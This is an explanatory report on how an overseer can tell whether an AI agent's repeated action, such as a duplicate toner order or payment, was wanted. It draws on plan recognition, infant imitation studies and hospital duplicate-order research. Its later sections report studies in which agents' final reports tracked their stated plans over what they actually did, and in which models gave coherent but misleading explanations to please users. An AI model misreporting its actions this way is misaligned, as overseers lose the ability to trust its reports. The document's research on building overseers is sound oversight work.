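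The infants could have relied on the words, the tone of voice, or some difference in how the adult moved. Sakkalou (2007) tested these possibilities in *Fourteen- to 18-Month-Olds Infer Intentions From Intonation*. In a replication with a similar result, 22 infants copied 68% of the intentional actions and 48% of the accidental ones. In a further experiment, 41 infants heard two unfamiliar Greek words. Half heard the first word in a satisfied tone and the second in a surprised, dissatisfied one, and the other half heard the reverse. The infants copied 75% of the intentional actions and 48% of the accidental ones, so tone alone was enough for them to distinguish the two. The movements seem to have revealed little about intention, because an adult who watched some of the recordings without sound identified the intentional actions only 58% of the time in the replication and 48% in the Greek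 experiment, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

During the infants' turns, the toy worked only if they performed the intentional action, so some of them may have learned which action to copy from the toy instead of the voice. On the first trial of the Greek experiment, the difference between intentional and accidental actions was not statistically significant for the group as a whole. It was significant for infants older than about 16 months, 63% of whom copied only the intentional action and 15% only the accidental one. The older infants were therefore using the tone before they could have learned from the toy.

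Infants may use a cue to tell intentional actions from accidental ones without inferring an intention. *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation* (Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues, 2013) reports a study that gave 37 infants two tasks, a month apart. At 13 months, the infants watched an adult hop a toy animal along a board, sometimes into a house. At 14 months, they did the Greek-word task, and as a group they did not favour the intentional actions. But infants who had copied the adult's apparent goal in the first task tended to copy the intentional actions in the second, with a correlation of 0.46. Because the two tasks share no obvious cue, Sakkalou and colleagues conclude that infants interpret behaviour in terms of mental states. The correlation could also arise if more attentive infants do better on both tasks.

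A "Woops!" is useful because it comes immediately from someone who knows what they meant to do. Agents rarely give such a signal. They reported completion in 90% of Li's episodes with a duplicate. Even if agents always reported completion after a wanted repeat, a completion report would multiply the odds that a repeat was wanted by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

### A worked example for the second toner order

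Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to several signals in the form of odds. The overseer starts with the odds that a repeat is wanted, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each signal. The ratio is the share of wanted repeats that show the signal divided by the share of unwanted repeats that show it. Suppose that the 10:04 order followed a timeout and had the same product, quantity and delivery speed as the first, but named a different recipient. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

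| Signal | Share of wanted repeats | Share of unwanted repeats | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout before the second order | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Same product, quantity and delivery speed | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Different recipient | 30% | 3% | 10 |

If 20% of this office's repeated orders are wanted, the starting odds that this one is wanted are 0.25. The timeout reduces the odds to 0.025, and the matching details reduce them further to 0.017. The new recipient raises them to 0.17, or a probability of 0.17/1.17, about 14%. The matching details have little effect because someone who wants two cartridges will often order the same thing twice.

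The starting figure matters a great deal, as the next table shows.

| Share of repeats wanted, before the signals | After the timeout | After the matching details | After the new recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| 50% | 9% | 6% | 40% |
| 80% | 29% | 21% | 73% |

An overseer would read the same log of two identical orders as a mistake in an office that almost never buys two of anything, and as deliberate in one whose staff place separate orders all day. The overseer's starting estimate has to be the share of repeats that are deliberate, not the share of all orders that are deliberate repeats. If a manager wants a second cartridge only once in a hundred orders, but agents duplicate orders by accident even more rarely, most of the repeats will still be wanted.

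Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent of each other among wanted repeats, and also among unwanted ones. Suppose the timeout leaves an error in the agent's log, an entry in the network log and an automatic alert. All three record the same event, so the last two add no information once the overseer has seen the first. If the overseer counts all three, it multiplies by 0.1 three times instead of once, and the final figure falls from 14% to 0.2%.

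Signals can also be related in less obvious ways, and ignoring this can also make the estimated chance that a repeat was wanted too low. Half of the unwanted repeats in the example follow a timeout, and most of those are presumably retries, which seldom change the recipient. If 0.5% of the unwanted repeats after a timeout name a new recipient, compared with 5.5% of the other unwanted repeats, the average is still 3%, as in the table. But this order followed a timeout, so the right ratio for the new recipient is 30/0.5, or 60. The odds become 1, and the chance that the manager wanted two cartridges is 50%, not 14%.

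The safest way to avoid such errors is to count how often past repeats with the same combination of signals were wanted. This requires many past cases, and rare combinations may have none. Even a correct figure does not settle what to do about the order, because the first order may have failed and asking the manager has drawbacks too.

### Applying models of people to AI agents

These models may not apply to language models, because researchers fitted them to people's judgements about familiar human mistakes and language models may go wrong in other ways. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses the phrase "distinctly non-humanlike" for a system that does badly on tasks people find easy and well on tasks they find hard.

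The best direct comparison supports only part of the objection. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles that require working out, from a few examples, the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a correct program for the puzzle, and the researchers kept any edited program that gave exactly the same wrong answer. They found such a program for 49% of the human errors and for 52% to 63% of the errors of two open models, one of them run at three levels of effort.

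In the recovered programs, both people and models tended towards rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. The most common error in both was using the wrong feature, such as recolouring the rightmost shape instead of the rarest. But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with a model's at 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Given a human error and a model's error on the same puzzle, simple classifiers could tell which was which about two thirds of the time. For the more accurate models, the classifiers were not reliably better than chance.

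These were one-off puzzles, and the method works best on errors close to the right answer, so the results are only weak direct evidence about repeated orders. They suggest that agents may make the same broad kinds of mistakes as people, but in different situations. A person will rarely forget buying toner two minutes ago, but an agent can lose all record of the order. Anyone who builds an overseer should therefore estimate the likelihood ratios from agents' own runs.

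Overseers cannot safely substitute intuition for such data. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected people's predictions of where a model would succeed after they had seen some of its answers. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them, because people had misjudged the models' abilities. People also interpret the same behaviour differently when they believe a machine produced it. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, showed 59 people short dialogues in which, for instance, one speaker says they ate fried chicken all day and the other praises their healthy diet. Participants were less likely to interpret such replies as ironic when they believed an AI had written them. A human overseer may similarly be too quick to dismiss an agent's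 second order as a glitch.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's wrong moves made sense given where it seemed to think things were. They had gpt-oss-20b walk to a goal square on a grid that it could see in full. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, falling to 79% on the largest. The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a rough map of where it placed itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. An observer who saw only the moves would have had to explain these mistakes as noise or as signs of a different goal. Some of the matches may be coincidences, since the agent had only four moves to choose from. Simple attempts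 to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity also did not work reliably.

Inverse planning would probably give the wrong answer in one case from the same study. When the researchers left a key on a grid with no door, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer would infer that the agent wanted the key, although its instructions gave it no use for one. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent might buy a second cartridge for a similar reason, if orders in its training data often came in pairs.

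Language model agents often write out their reasoning, which gives an overseer evidence the viewers of the maze animations didn't have. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), an evaluator reads the reasoning of agents that operate computers to determine whether an agent was aiming for the harm it did or caused it by mistake while pursuing a harmless goal. In the toner case, the line "the order timed out, so I will place it again" would be strong evidence of a retry.

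Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider labels based on written reasoning sound for current models but doubt that they will always be enough. They argue that a language model's beliefs and goals are hard to establish, and that there may sometimes be no fact about what they are. They compare the problem to interpreting the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Seeing what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical would help to distinguish these explanations, and researchers can similarly vary a model's prompt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns that many studies of AI scheming describe models as having beliefs and desires when the studies' findings do not justify it.

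An overseer of repeated orders can avoid much of this dispute. The worked example depends on how often, and in what circumstances, agents place a second order when the user wanted one effect and when the user wanted two. Researchers can count this in test runs where they set the user's wishes themselves, without deciding whether the agent intended anything.

Having a language model judge the log, instead of counting, may give an overconfident answer when the log contains only a few actions, such as two toner orders. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tested leading models on standard goal recognition problems, where the recogniser picks from a fixed list of goals. The models were overconfident when given only a few actions, and they became less accurate as plans grew longer and the list of goals grew.

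## Students in a virtual laboratory: when a plan recogniser should ask

If two toner orders leave an overseer unsure what was wanted, it can ask. In chemistry lessons that use VirtualLabs, software that lets students run experiments by pouring simulated chemicals between flasks, researchers have studied when a program should ask. VirtualLabs logs every pour. Classes are usually too large for a teacher to watch every student, so a program that could work out each student's plan from the log would be useful. But students constantly repeat actions, for both good and bad reasons.

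### Why students pour twice

Amir and Gal, in *Plan Recognition in Virtual Laboratories* (2011), describe a student who had to make at least 800 ml of 7 M (moles per litre) nitric acid from a 15.4 M solution. The student filled a 100 ml flask with the strong acid and emptied it into a larger one four times. These repeats were deliberate, because the student wanted 400 ml and the small flask held only a quarter of that. The student then added 510 ml of water, which diluted the acid too far, to 6.77 M. The student added 10 ml of acid, then another 10 ml, then 5 ml, checking the concentration along the way, and reached 7 M. The result of each pour determined whether the next was needed. Another student got the concentration wrong twice and restarted the whole procedure each time.

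Amir and Gal's program explains such logs with a plan library, whose recipes break each goal into steps. One recipe allows a pour from one flask to another to consist of two smaller pours between the same flasks, as long as the volumes add up. The recipe also applies to the smaller pours, so the program can group the pours of 10, 10 and 5 ml into a single addition of 25 ml. A similar recipe for the office agent would let two toner orders count as one purchase of two cartridges.

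The program worked from complete logs of 20 to 187 actions. An expert who had helped develop VirtualLabs checked its explanations of ten logs and judged them all correct. For the student who started over, the program produced three separate plans, one for each attempt. The student had used different flasks each time, which probably helped, because the recipe for repeated pours requires the same flasks. The flasks worked a little like idempotency keys, marking which pours belonged together. Two identical toner orders have no such mark, so the recipe for buying two cartridges fits them equally well whether the manager wanted two or the agent forgot it had already ordered one.

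### When a step is no longer pending

In Goldman and colleagues' model of plan recognition, a repeated action needs a special explanation because a step leaves the agent's pending set, the steps it could take next, once the agent picks it. The agent first chooses one or more plans, which determine the pending set. Each time it picks a step, any steps that were waiting for that one enter the set.

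Suppose restocking consists of ordering toner and then filing the receipt. At first, only the order is pending. After the 10:02 order, only filing the receipt is pending. A step can enter the pending set only if the agent has not already done it, so the 10:04 order cannot be part of this plan. Taken literally, the rules give it a probability of zero. The recogniser can explain the order by adding a second purchase with its own order step. It could also treat the order as a mistake if the model allowed for errors, but the model does not.

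Two goals do not always require two actions. In the model's space station example, an operator who wants more power and more oxygen needs to open the access panel and start the generator only once. If an overseer finds that two orders served two goals, such as supplying toner to two printers, it still has to check whether one order would have met both.

Later steps can help to decide between one purchase and two. Once the operator has started the generator, the model gives the power and oxygen goals a probability of 64% each. The operator may have both goals, so the figures need not add up to 100%. After two unrelated steps, with the oxygen unit still off, power rises to 83% and oxygen falls to 31%. Similarly, if the 10:04 order began a separate purchase for the copy room, the agent should soon file a second receipt, and each further step without one makes that explanation less likely. But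 the supplier may send the cartridge while the overseer waits for this evidence.

The model also treats an action differently if the agent did not choose it. In one example, an agent's first step fits two plans, each with a probability of 67%, and the next step belongs only to the first plan. If the agent takes that step, the first plan becomes certain and the second falls to 33%. If an assistant program takes the step on the agent's behalf, both stay at 67%. By the same reasoning, if a client library automatically resends an order, the repeat is no evidence that the agent wanted two cartridges.

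### Thousands of explanations for seven actions

Each new pour can continue an existing plan or start another, so the possible explanations multiply. There are up to 877 ways to group seven pours, and each group may fit several plans. In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2016) counted the explanations that a standard recogniser produced for 35 VirtualLabs logs. On average, 19 explanations fitted the first three actions, 363 fitted the first five, and 11,759 fitted the first seven, though some logs had more than 32,000 by then. In a simulated test with a different plan library, the average never rose above 32.

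One response is to discard unpromising explanations as the log grows. Mirsky, Gal and Shieber (2017) describe *CRADLE*, a recogniser with several filters for this. One filter removes explanations that involve more separate plans than average, and another removes those in which new actions have stopped extending an existing plan. With the best filters, CRADLE finished almost all of the 35 logs in under ten seconds each, while the standard recogniser, which has no filters, finished at most 30% of them within 100 seconds.

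Chemistry education researchers compared the two programs' explanations on shortened logs. In 100 of 105 comparisons, they rated CRADLE's explanation at least as highly as the other program's. In the other five, the student had begun a plan and then abandoned it, and CRADLE had discarded the explanation that included it. Abandoned plans matter more outside a simulation. If the office agent orders toner from one supplier, gives up on it and orders from another, the first supplier may still send a cartridge. A program that prefers explanations with fewer plans will also tend to treat two toner orders as parts of one purchase, whatever the manager wanted.

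### Actions that fit no plan

CRADLE can also leave an action out of its explanation. If an action can neither extend an existing plan nor start a new one, CRADLE treats it as exogenous, meaning a mistake or an exploration outside the student's plans.

This never happened in VirtualLabs, because the library described general laboratory operations and any pour could be the start of one. A student who poured the wrong chemical therefore appeared to have begun a new plan. The same researchers also tested CRADLE on TinkerPlots, software for teaching statistics, with a library that described ideal solutions to particular problems. On average, 9.13 of the 27.7 actions in a TinkerPlots log were exogenous. For instance, one student set a simulated device for drawing random samples to "urn" and then changed it to "spinner". The solution needed only one setting, so the other was left over.

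An overseer's library therefore has to specify how many cartridges the manager wants, because a general recipe for buying toner will fit any number of orders. If the recipe is for one cartridge, a second order will be left over, but the recogniser may still leave out the wrong one. An expert confirmed 22 of CRADLE's 24 explanations for TinkerPlots. In the other two, the student had built two sampling devices and CRADLE had put the wrong one in the solution.

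Removing repeated actions before plan recognition makes the problem look much easier. *Session Analysis using Plan Recognition* (Mirsky, Gal and Tolpin, 2017) studied customers' visits to a large financial company's website, and noted that a customer may make several purchases, or may press a button twice by mistake. The preliminary system discarded every relevant observation that repeated the previous one, which cut the average number of observations per visit from 9.68 to 3.68. For new customers adding an account, the full preprocessing reduced the number of explanations from about 146 to 1.33. This greatly helps an analyst who wants to know roughly what a customer was doing. But if a customer makes the same payment twice in a row, the second payment disappears from the analysis, whether or not the customer intended it.

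Other recognisers keep the extra actions but give them little influence. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) infers goals from landmarks, which are facts or steps common to every plan for a goal. A stray action usually matches no landmark, so it has little effect on the inferred goal. The paper's definition of noise requires a recorded action that differs from the one the agent performed, as when a sensor fails. It would not cover a log that recorded one toner order twice.

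All these methods treat extra actions as an obstacle to finding the agent's goal. The overseer may already know the goal, since the manager asked for toner. It has to judge the extra action, which these methods ignore or remove.

### Narrowing the explanations with questions

In Mirsky, Stern and colleagues' method, a program keeps the competing explanations of a student's actions and asks the student questions to choose between them. Suppose a student has to find out which of four chemicals react with each other, and begins by mixing A and B. The student might be testing the chemicals in pairs or putting all four in one flask. The program selects one candidate plan and asks whether it is part of what the student intends. The student answers yes or no and does not have to describe a whole strategy.

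A plan may still have gaps when the program asks about it, and this makes pruning harder than it sounds. Suppose that an overseer is considering three explanations of the agent's toner orders:

- The agent is buying two cartridges, and the destination is still open.
- The agent is buying toner for the third floor, and the quantity is still open.
- The agent is buying exactly one cartridge, and the second order is a mistake.

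The overseer asks whether the agent plans to buy two cartridges, and the answer is yes. The second explanation does not mention two cartridges, but it stays because the full plan could be to buy two cartridges for the third floor. After a yes, the overseer keeps every explanation containing a plan that could develop into the same more detailed plan as the one in the question. This removes only the third explanation. After a no, the overseer removes every explanation containing the plan in the question or a more detailed version of it. This removes the first explanation but keeps the second, since the agent may be buying one cartridge for the third floor.

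Mirsky and colleagues prove that these rules never remove an explanation that could still grow into the right one. If the answer is yes, the agent's real plan completes the plan in the question. An explanation that can grow into the right one contains a plan that the real plan also completes. That plan and the plan in the question therefore share a completion, so the rule keeps the explanation. If the answer is no, none of the agent's real plans completes the plan in the question. The rule removes only explanations containing a plan that already completes it. Adding detail cannot change that, so these explanations could never have become the right one.

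The proof assumes that the answers are truthful and that the starting list contains the right explanation. CRADLE's filters can violate the second assumption, because if they have already discarded the student's abandoned first plan, no series of questions will restore it to the list.

#### Choosing the question

The best-performing version of the method chooses the question that is expected to leave the least uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ P log₂ P, where the sum covers the probabilities of the remaining explanations. Entropy is zero when only one explanation is left. For each possible question, the program computes

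P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)

and asks the question with the lowest result. Suppose the overseer gives these invented probabilities to four explanations of the second toner order.

| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Retry after a lost reply | 50% |
| Second cartridge for the third floor | 20% |
| Cartridge for the copy room | 20% |
| Replacement for a damaged cartridge | 10% |

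The entropy starts at 1.76 bits. Asking whether the order was a retry leaves 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.52 = 0.76 bits on average. Asking whether it was for the copy room leaves 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.30 = 1.04 bits, so the overseer should ask about the retry first. Asking whether the agent was buying toner at all would leave 1.76 bits, because the answer is the same under every explanation.

The table shows the average number of questions the program needed to narrow the explanations as far as possible when it chose questions at random and when it chose them using information gain.

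| Actions seen | VirtualLabs, random | VirtualLabs, information gain | Simulated test, random | Simulated test, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 24.0 | 13.4 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| 7 | 27.8 | 18.3 | 28.7 | 18.4 |

After seven actions, choosing questions by information gain saved about 10 questions in each domain, or roughly a third. A simpler method, asking about the plan with the highest total probability, did nearly as well in VirtualLabs, with 18.9 questions. In VirtualLabs, the questions usually left only one explanation. In the simulated test, about 30% of the explanations remained after the program had asked every useful question, because no other question could separate them.

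These results are weak evidence of how real students would respond. Experts had labelled the right explanation for each VirtualLabs log, and the answers presumably came from those labels. A student who had to answer 18 questions about seven pours would probably give up or start guessing.

An overseer needs far fewer questions, because it does not have to identify the whole plan. In the toner example, the last three explanations all imply that it should let the order through. A question that distinguishes the third floor from the copy room would still score well on information gain, but the answer would not change what the overseer does. It only has to ask whether a second cartridge is wanted, and sometimes even that question is not worth asking.

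### When a question is worth its cost

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a general way to decide when a program should act, do nothing or ask. Its example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and chose the option with the highest expected utility. This produced two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and opened the calendar without asking above the higher one.

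The same approach works for repeats. Let p be the chance that a repeat is accidental, which the overseer can estimate from likelihood ratios as in the earlier toner example. Let D be the cost of a duplicate, B the cost of blocking a repeat that the user wanted, and Q the cost of a question. Assume that the first action definitely took effect and that the answer will be truthful. The expected costs are then:

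- pD for allowing the repeat
- (1 − p)B for blocking it
- Q for asking and then doing what the answer implies

Asking is cheaper than allowing if p is greater than Q/D, and cheaper than blocking if p is less than 1 − Q/B. So the overseer should ask when

Q/D < p < 1 − Q/B

This range exists only if Q is less than DB/(D + B). If Q is greater than that, the overseer should never ask, and should instead block the repeat when p is greater than B/(B + D) and allow it otherwise.

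The next table compares a toner order with a $5,000 payment to a contractor. The costs are invented.

| | Toner | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a duplicate, D | $3 | $1,000 |
| Cost of a blocked repeat, B | $6 | $100 |
| Cost of a question, Q | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Expected cost of allowing, if p is 50% | $1.50 | $500 |
| Expected cost of blocking, if p is 50% | $3 | $50 |
| Values of p for which asking is best | None | 0.25% to 97.5% |

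Asking about the toner would not be worthwhile at any value of p unless the question cost less than $2, so the overseer should not ask. It should allow the second order unless it is at least two-thirds sure that the order is accidental. For the payment, it should ask unless it is almost certain either way. The overseer has to weigh this itself, because agents might not. Li found that agents were no more careful with writes that they could not undo, such as emails, than with other writes.

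How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when it arrives. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because users took longer to read them. If an overseer is holding a toner order that nobody needs today, it can save the question until the manager is free. It has less freedom to wait when it is holding a payment due within the hour.

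The calculation does not cover a first order that timed out, because blocking the second order could then leave the office without toner, even after a truthful answer.

### Asking the agent for its reasons

An overseer could ask the agent about a repeat instead of interrupting the user. This takes little effort, but the answer has to be accurate enough to change the decision. Suppose that p is 50% for the contractor's payment and that the agent's answer is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. If the agent answers that the user wanted a second payment, there is still a 10% chance that the payment is accidental. Allowing it would cost 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 on average, and blocking it would cost 0.9 × $100 = $90. The overseer should therefore block the payment whatever the agent answers. The answer can change the decision only if its error rate is below about 9%.

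There is some evidence that models' explanations contain real information about their decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Five predictor models then guessed how each model would answer a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. The score was

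(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so an improvement from 75% to 80% would score 0.2. The models' explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some knowledge of its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. These figures come from single decisions between two options, so they do not give an error rate for questions about repeated orders. Still, error rates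 in that range could easily make an agent's answer about the contractor's payment useless.

The counterfactual test can also check an agent's explanation. If an agent says it repeated an order because of a timeout, it should not order again once it has seen a confirmation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar idea to train models. The method adds a detail to a prompt and counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions the detail exactly when the detail changed the model's decision. Training then rewards faithful explanations.

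Asking can disturb what the overseer wants to measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that asking for an explanation may influence the decision, and that models may give coherent but misleading reasons out of a tendency to please. An overseer that asks an agent "Did you mean to order two?" may get a yes because the question suggests one.

The reasons an agent writes before acting can be unreliable too. In one test in *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to begin its reasoning by denying that humans cause climate change, and its final answer was almost the same as before. The written reasoning apparently had little effect on the answer. The test used a question with a well-known answer, though, and an agent might depend more on its reasoning when deciding how much toner to buy.

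An agent can also state the relevant fact correctly and then act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined 200 runs in which gpt-oss-20b moved around a grid. In three of the failures it describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, then tried to move that way anyway. These selected examples cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that an agent might write "one cartridge is already on its way" and then order another.

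Explanations after a mistake need the same caution. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify which of several answers a teenager had written, then explained their choices after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". In separate sessions, it was the least accurate of the six models and the most confident. A thoughtful apology for a duplicate order is therefore weak evidence that the agent understands what went wrong or will avoid it next time.

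*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs in 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. This is partly to be expected, since few developers want to read about every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. If the office agent planned one order and placed two, its report might mention only one. The comparison used only six broad types of action, so it could not have detected this error, but it gives an overseer good reason to check the log, which the agent does not write.

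### Asking the user instead

In VirtualLabs, the student who pours the chemicals is also the person whose intentions matter, so one question to the student covers both why they poured and whether the pour was wanted. With an AI agent, these questions go to different parties, since the agent may be able to explain why it placed the 10:04 order, but only the manager can say whether the office wanted a second cartridge. Even a truthful agent may have misread its instructions or lost the record of its first order.

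The agent's answer is still useful for deciding what to check. If the agent mentions a timeout, the overseer can look for the first order at the supplier. If the agent mentions the copy room, the overseer can look for that in the manager's instructions and may no longer need to ask anyone. If a question to the manager is still worthwhile, the overseer should base it on the log and ask for a number: "The agent ordered one toner cartridge at 10:02 and another at 10:04. How many do you want in total?" The manager can answer that without knowing the agent's plans, and the answer will also apply if the agent tries to place a third order.

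## Duplicate medication orders in hospitals

Many hospitals' ordering systems already prompt people to confirm that they mean to repeat an order. If a doctor orders a drug that the patient is already due to receive, the software can show a warning. The doctor then cancels the order, changes it, or overrides the warning. A mistake can harm the patient. *Duplicate Prescription Patterns in Patients With Substance Use Disorders* cites a Swiss hospital where overlapping prescriptions for anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, led to bleeding in 7.4% of cases.

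### What counts as a duplicate

Hospitals generally look for three kinds of duplicate: the same order entered twice, the same drug in a different order (at another dose, for instance), and two drugs from the same class, which a system that compared only drug names would miss. In *Duplicate Medication Order Errors*, Bocknek, Kim and colleagues (2022) found 304 duplicate errors in safety reports from 95 healthcare facilities. Of these, 43% involved the same order, 23% the same drug and 32% the same class. The three drugs most often involved in same-class errors were all anticoagulants, according to *Duplicate medication order errors*, a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

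But a doctor can have good reasons to order any of these matches. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, list several that doctors have given, such as a patient needing two strengths of one drug, moving from one drug to another, or being on a long-term combination. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, describe a doctor who has to combine tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose of warfarin, an anticoagulant, which can set off several duplicate warnings. Doctors who answered a Swiss survey, *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, complained that their systems missed real duplicates but also flagged different opioids that a patient needed in the recovery room and later on the ward.

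Researchers who count duplicate orders have to decide which matches to leave out. Magid, Forrer and Shaha (2012), in *Duplicate Orders*, counted two active orders for the same drug at any dose, with four exceptions, including orders for different purposes, such as acetaminophen for pain and for fever, and dose ranges, such as one pill for mild pain and two for severe pain. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, required the same drug, route and dose, so two orders for 5 mg of intravenous morphine matched, but one for 5 mg and one for 2 mg did not. They counted a match as unintentional only if somebody cancelled one of the two orders during the same visit.

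### How electronic ordering creates duplicates

Electronic ordering prevents many errors caused by handwriting and missing details, but it can make duplicates more common. In an orthopaedic unit described in *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of medications with a prescribing error fell from 30.1% to 2.4% after the unit switched from paper to electronic ordering, but duplicated treatments rose from 7 of 1,593 medications to 25 of 1,388.

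Tosha Wetterneck, a hospital doctor and researcher, and colleagues (2011) found a larger increase in two intensive care units, comparing about 4,000 patient-days before the hospital introduced electronic ordering with about 4,000 afterwards. Duplicate ordering errors rose from 48 to 167, or from 2.6% to 8.1% of all medication errors, even though the new system had duplicate warnings. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, because the nurses looking for errors could use these warnings as an additional source after the switch from paper.

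In a 2011 interview with Today's Hospitalist, *Fewer duplicate orders with CPOE* (computerized provider order entry), Wetterneck described the causes of duplicate orders. On ward rounds, several people each had a computer. If the group agreed to replace a patient's potassium, any of them could enter the order, then or later. When there was only a paper chart, one person wrote the order and the others could see on the chart that it was done. Identical orders also appeared around shift changes, because the outgoing doctor often did not mention what they had already ordered. The incoming doctor could look up recent orders, but only on a different screen.

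The software missed some of these duplicates because it matched both the drug and the route, so potassium by drip and potassium by mouth did not count as duplicates. It also compared new orders only with active ones. An order for a single dose stopped being active once a nurse had given it, so a second order for the same dose raised no warning. An overseer that compared the office agent's 10:04 toner order only with the supplier's open orders would make the same mistake if the supplier had already shipped the first cartridge.

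Magid and colleagues studied a 205-bed orthopaedic hospital in New York, starting shortly after it introduced electronic ordering in 2007. Every Tuesday evening for 84 weeks, they downloaded all active orders, and a pharmacist inspected the matches. They found 5,442 duplicates among 316,160 orders. In 76% of the duplicates, the two orders came from different prescribers.

Many duplicates came from order sets, which are prepared lists of orders that a doctor can place together. In 24% of cases somebody had entered the same set twice, and in another 28% two different sets contained the same drug. This often happened around surgery. In the paper system, a clerk removed a patient's earlier orders when the patient went to the operating room. The software kept them active until a prescriber cancelled them, so the post-surgery set duplicated the admission set. In the outpatient surgery unit, anaesthetists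 and surgeons both ordered pain relief for after the operation.

The hospital removed drugs from order sets, retrained staff, clarified who should order what, and added warnings for particular drugs. Duplicates fell from 3.7% of orders in the first five weeks to 0.9% in the last five. The effect of each change cannot be separated, because the hospital made so many at once and there was no comparison hospital, and staff might have improved with practice anyway. Magid and colleagues also do not know how common duplicates were when orders were written on paper. Duplicates by a single prescriber fell by 91%, while those involving two prescribers fell by 74%, so by the end 84% of the remaining duplicates involved two prescribers.

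The same problem could arise in an office where the manager and two agents can all order toner. Each agent could have a perfect record of its own orders and still duplicate someone else's. An overseer should therefore compare an order with everything the office has bought, not just with the same agent's earlier orders.

### Showing people the first order

A simpler remedy than a warning is to show the earlier order before anyone places another. Horng and colleagues put a red highlight around the checkbox for any order already placed during the patient's emergency department visit. They compared the year before each change with the year after.

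| Type of order | Unintentional duplicates, year before | Year after | Adjusted change when the highlight began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 4,485 | 2,731 | 49% fewer |
| Scans and X-rays | 956 | 782 | 40% fewer |
| Medications | 225 | 287 | No clear change |

The result for medications is inconclusive because there were so few duplicates that the data are compatible with anything from a halving to more than a doubling. Test and medication orders also differ in who places them. Nurses often order tests under a standing protocol, so a doctor may not know about them, whereas a duplicate medication order would normally require two doctors to order the same drug. The improvement for tests resembles a result from Chen and colleagues, in which restoring the record of an agent's last call made the agent much less likely to repeat it.

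### Why most warnings are false alarms

Doctors override many duplicate warnings, and reviewers usually agree with them. Nanji and colleagues studied these overrides at a US hospital over three years. According to Poly and colleagues, doctors treating inpatients overrode 51.9% of duplicate warnings, and reviewers who compared the orders with guidelines considered 98% of the overrides appropriate. In a companion study of outpatients, doctors overrode 28.6%, and 82% of the overrides were appropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) cautions that the inpatient study covered one institution with an older, home-grown system.

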